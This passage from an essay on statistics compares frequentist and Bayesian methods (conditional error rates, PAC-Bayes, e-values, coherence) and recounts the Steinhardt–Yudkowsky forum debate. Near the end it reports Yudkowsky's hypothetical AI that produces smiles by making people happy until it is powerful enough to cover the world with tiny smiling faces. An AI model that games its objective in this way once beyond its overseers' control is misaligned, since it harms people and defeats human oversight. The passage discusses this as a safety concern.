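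Averaging is the right choice for some purposes. Peña and Berger imagine a factory that regularly checks whether its parts have a diameter of 1 or have drifted to 1.1. An old and a new instrument are each available half the time, and the company wants a false alarm rate of 5% overall. Their printed figures don't match the precision they give for the new instrument, so the figures here assume standard deviations of 0.1 for the old instrument and 0.02 for the new one. Allowing 5% false alarms with each instrument detects 63% of faults. The best plan allows 9.6% with the old instrument and 0.4% with the new one, and detects 69%. The company repeats the test many times and pays for the total number of errors, unlike a scientist who reports one measurement.

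An error rate sometimes leaves out information visible in the data. Suppose each observation is either θ − 1 or θ + 1, with equal probability, and we estimate θ from two observations as the smaller one plus 1. The estimate is right 75% of the time on average, but that figure is wrong for any particular pair of observations, because the estimate is certainly right if the two differ and right only half the time if they are the same.

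In 1994, James Berger, Lawrence Brown and Robert Wolpert showed how far a frequentist can take this kind of conditioning when testing one specific distribution against another. Suppose a single observation x is normal with variance 1 and has mean −1 under the null hypothesis and 1 under the alternative. A test that rejects the null hypothesis when x is positive has a type I error rate of 15.9%. The conditional test instead reports the error rate among repetitions in which x is as far from zero as the observed value, on either side. If the null hypothesis is true, a fraction 1/(1 + e^(2|x|)) of these repetitions are false rejections.

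| Observation | Ordinary error rate | Conditional error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 27% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 12% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 1.8% |

The conditional rates are real long-run frequencies, and they also equal the posterior probability of the null hypothesis when the prior odds are even. Berger, Brown and Wolpert extended the method to sequential tests, where it works even if the stopping rule isn't fully specified. So when there are only two specific hypotheses, a statistician doesn't have to choose between an error rate and a probability for the case at hand. With a range of alternatives, the error rate under the alternative is again an average over a prior.

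### Whether the repaired methods update knowledge

A Bayesian could accept that PAC-Bayes bounds and e-processes are valid but still deny that they update knowledge. On this view, updating means using data to revise a degree of belief, and these methods contain no degrees of belief.

PAC-Bayes is open to this criticism because its bound holds for any prior fixed beforehand, whether or not anyone believes it. In Lugosi and Neu's derivation, the prior is the starting point of a learner that exists only in the proof. The posterior is not a belief either. Suppose two rules have equal prior mass and make 100 and 110 errors on 1,000 points. With the weights e^(−λnL̂), the posterior odds on the better rule are 2.7 to 1 when λ = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 when λ = 1. The same bound holds for both posteriors, so these odds cannot measure how strongly the data support one rule over the other.

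The best reply is that the prior works like a bet that the information behind it is good, and if it is, the bound is tighter. A PAC-Bayes learner does learn a limit on how often a certain predictor errs, and Recursive PAC-Bayes revises that limit as data arrive. But this is knowledge about the predictor, and it doesn't give the probability that a particular explanation of the data is true.

E-processes raise a similar question. Chugg and colleagues describe testing a random number generator by compressing its output with a file compression program. The number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value against the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips. If the program shortens 1,000 bits to 980, the e-value is 2^20, or about a million. This is strong evidence that the bits are not random, but nobody would conclude that they came from the distribution implied by the compression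 program.

Even when an e-value is a Bayes factor, it must be combined with prior odds to determine how strongly to believe a hypothesis. Suppose a test of a new drug and a test of telepathy both give a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of an effect. Someone who started with even odds that the drug has an effect now has odds of 20 to 1 in favor. If the same person started with odds of a million to one against telepathy, the odds are still 50,000 to 1 against it.

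Chugg and colleagues compare e-values with other measures of evidence on 21 criteria from the Bayesian, likelihood and error-rate traditions. The table shows six of these criteria. The Bayes factor here uses a personal prior that does not depend on the experiment's design.

| Criterion | p-value | Bayes factor | E-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits the rate of false alarms | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
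| Can count against one hypothesis without a stated rival | Yes | No | Yes |
| A given value means the same at any sample size | No | Yes | Yes |
| Favours the true hypothesis as data accumulate | No | Yes | Some do |
| Obeys the likelihood principle | No | Yes | Some do, in part |
| Combines studies when earlier results decide whether to run the next | No | Yes, without error rates | Yes, with error rates |

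Chugg and colleagues warn against using the list as a scorecard, since the criteria do not all matter equally. They also concede that an e-value depends on how the analyst chooses to bet, so the data and the hypothesis alone do not determine the evidence, but they reply that p-values and Bayes factors also involve choices.

For a single null distribution, the coin example suggests that the two traditions are less opposed than the debate implies. The Bayes factor is 1.43 under both stopping rules, as Savage would want. It is also an e-process, so it limits false rejections, as Birnbaum wanted. However, it has less power, since 1.43 is hardly any evidence, whereas one of the p-values was significant.

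### The case from coherence

Many Bayesians would say that these comparisons miss the main point, which is that only Bayesian beliefs are *coherent*. Suppose you will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a coin lands heads, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it lands tails. Someone can sell you both, and you lose 20 cents however the coin lands. The premises of the Dutch book argument are that your degrees of belief commit you to buying or selling bets at matching prices, and that it is irrational to accept bets that together are sure to lose. It follows that degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. Another version covers planned changes in belief and leads to Bayes' theorem.

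Error rates fail this test if we use them as betting odds. In the example with observations at θ − 1 and θ + 1, suppose a frequentist will buy or sell, for 75 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the estimate is right. An opponent who has seen the data can buy when the observations differ, for a certain profit of 25 cents, and sell when they are the same, for an average profit of 25 cents.

But an e-value or a confidence level is not an offer to bet at those odds, so its user has not accepted the first premise. This defence has a drawback, since people have to act on their conclusions. The e-posterior is one attempt to guide actions without betting odds, but its bounds can be very wide.

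Coherence also doesn't make beliefs accurate. In the earlier normal example, the analyst whose credible intervals usually missed a true mean of 4 was coherent. An analyst may reasonably want both a Dutch book argument, which rules out beliefs that contradict each other, and a frequentist guarantee, which protects against beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

### Steinhardt's defence of frequentist methods

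LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, has long promoted Bayesian thinking. In 2014, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt posted *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* there. Steinhardt once believed that everything should have a Bayesian explanation, but he argues in the post that this is not the most productive way to see the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied in the comments.

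Steinhardt cares more about whether beliefs are accurate than whether they are consistent with each other. He suggests that a trader whose program earns thousands of dollars has more useful work to do than checking that no subset of its trades is sure to lose. Yudkowsky answered that if a method allows sure losses, some of its answers must be wrong, even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. This is a good reason to reject the method as an ideal of reasoning, but it does not help someone who has limited computing power and doubts the prior, which is the situation Steinhardt had in mind.

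They also disagreed about the *complete class theorem*. Roughly, for any decision rule, there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well whatever the truth is. Steinhardt accepts this but points out that the theorem does not identify a good prior. The post compares every Bayesian rule to a local optimum, and many local optima are poor. Frequentist methods such as minimax, which minimizes the worst-case loss, select a particular rule. Yudkowsky said that he understood this theorem least of those he relied on, and that a better target would be the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected utility maximization from rules for consistent choice. Steinhardt gave essentially the same answer about that theorem.

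Another of Steinhardt's examples is recovering a long list of unknown numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. A standard frequentist method quickly finds the exact answer in nearly all random cases, while the full Bayesian calculation is intractable. Yudkowsky did not consider this an objection, because he saw Bayesianism as a background theory that explains why good algorithms work, not as a set of algorithms. Another commenter's example makes this view harder to defend. A known algorithm can recover a certain pattern of independence among four variables, but the commenter knew of no way to write down the likelihood that a Bayesian explanation would need.

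Two later posts on the forum take Steinhardt's side. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that the strongest theorems in favour of Bayesianism assume that a decent frequentist approach already works. *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* claims "an absolute victory" for frequentists in machine learning, but that depends on what counts as frequentist. Steinhardt's post applies the word to every non-Bayesian method, and one commenter objected that most algorithms belong to neither school. Most neural networks have no useful bound on their error rate, so their success is weak evidence for frequentist guarantees.

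The most important disagreement was about which assumptions a guarantee needs. Steinhardt's main example was the regret bound, which guarantees that a gambler can do almost as well as the best of a billion advisers, without assuming anything about how the races turn out. Yudkowsky doubted that such bounds could protect against a change of context. He imagined an AI that is given the task of producing smiles and does so by making people happy, until it becomes powerful enough to cover the world with tiny smiling faces instead. Its good record up to then would have been no evidence that it was safe. Steinhardt suggested letting the AI consult its programmers for a small penalty, but admitted this was only a sketch.

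Steinhardt also argued that a Bayesian has the same problem. For every theory that fits the past, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until the next decision and then predicts disaster. No data can distinguish the two in advance. A Bayesian assigns the longer theory a low prior probability, which is also an assumption about the future, though a less visible one.
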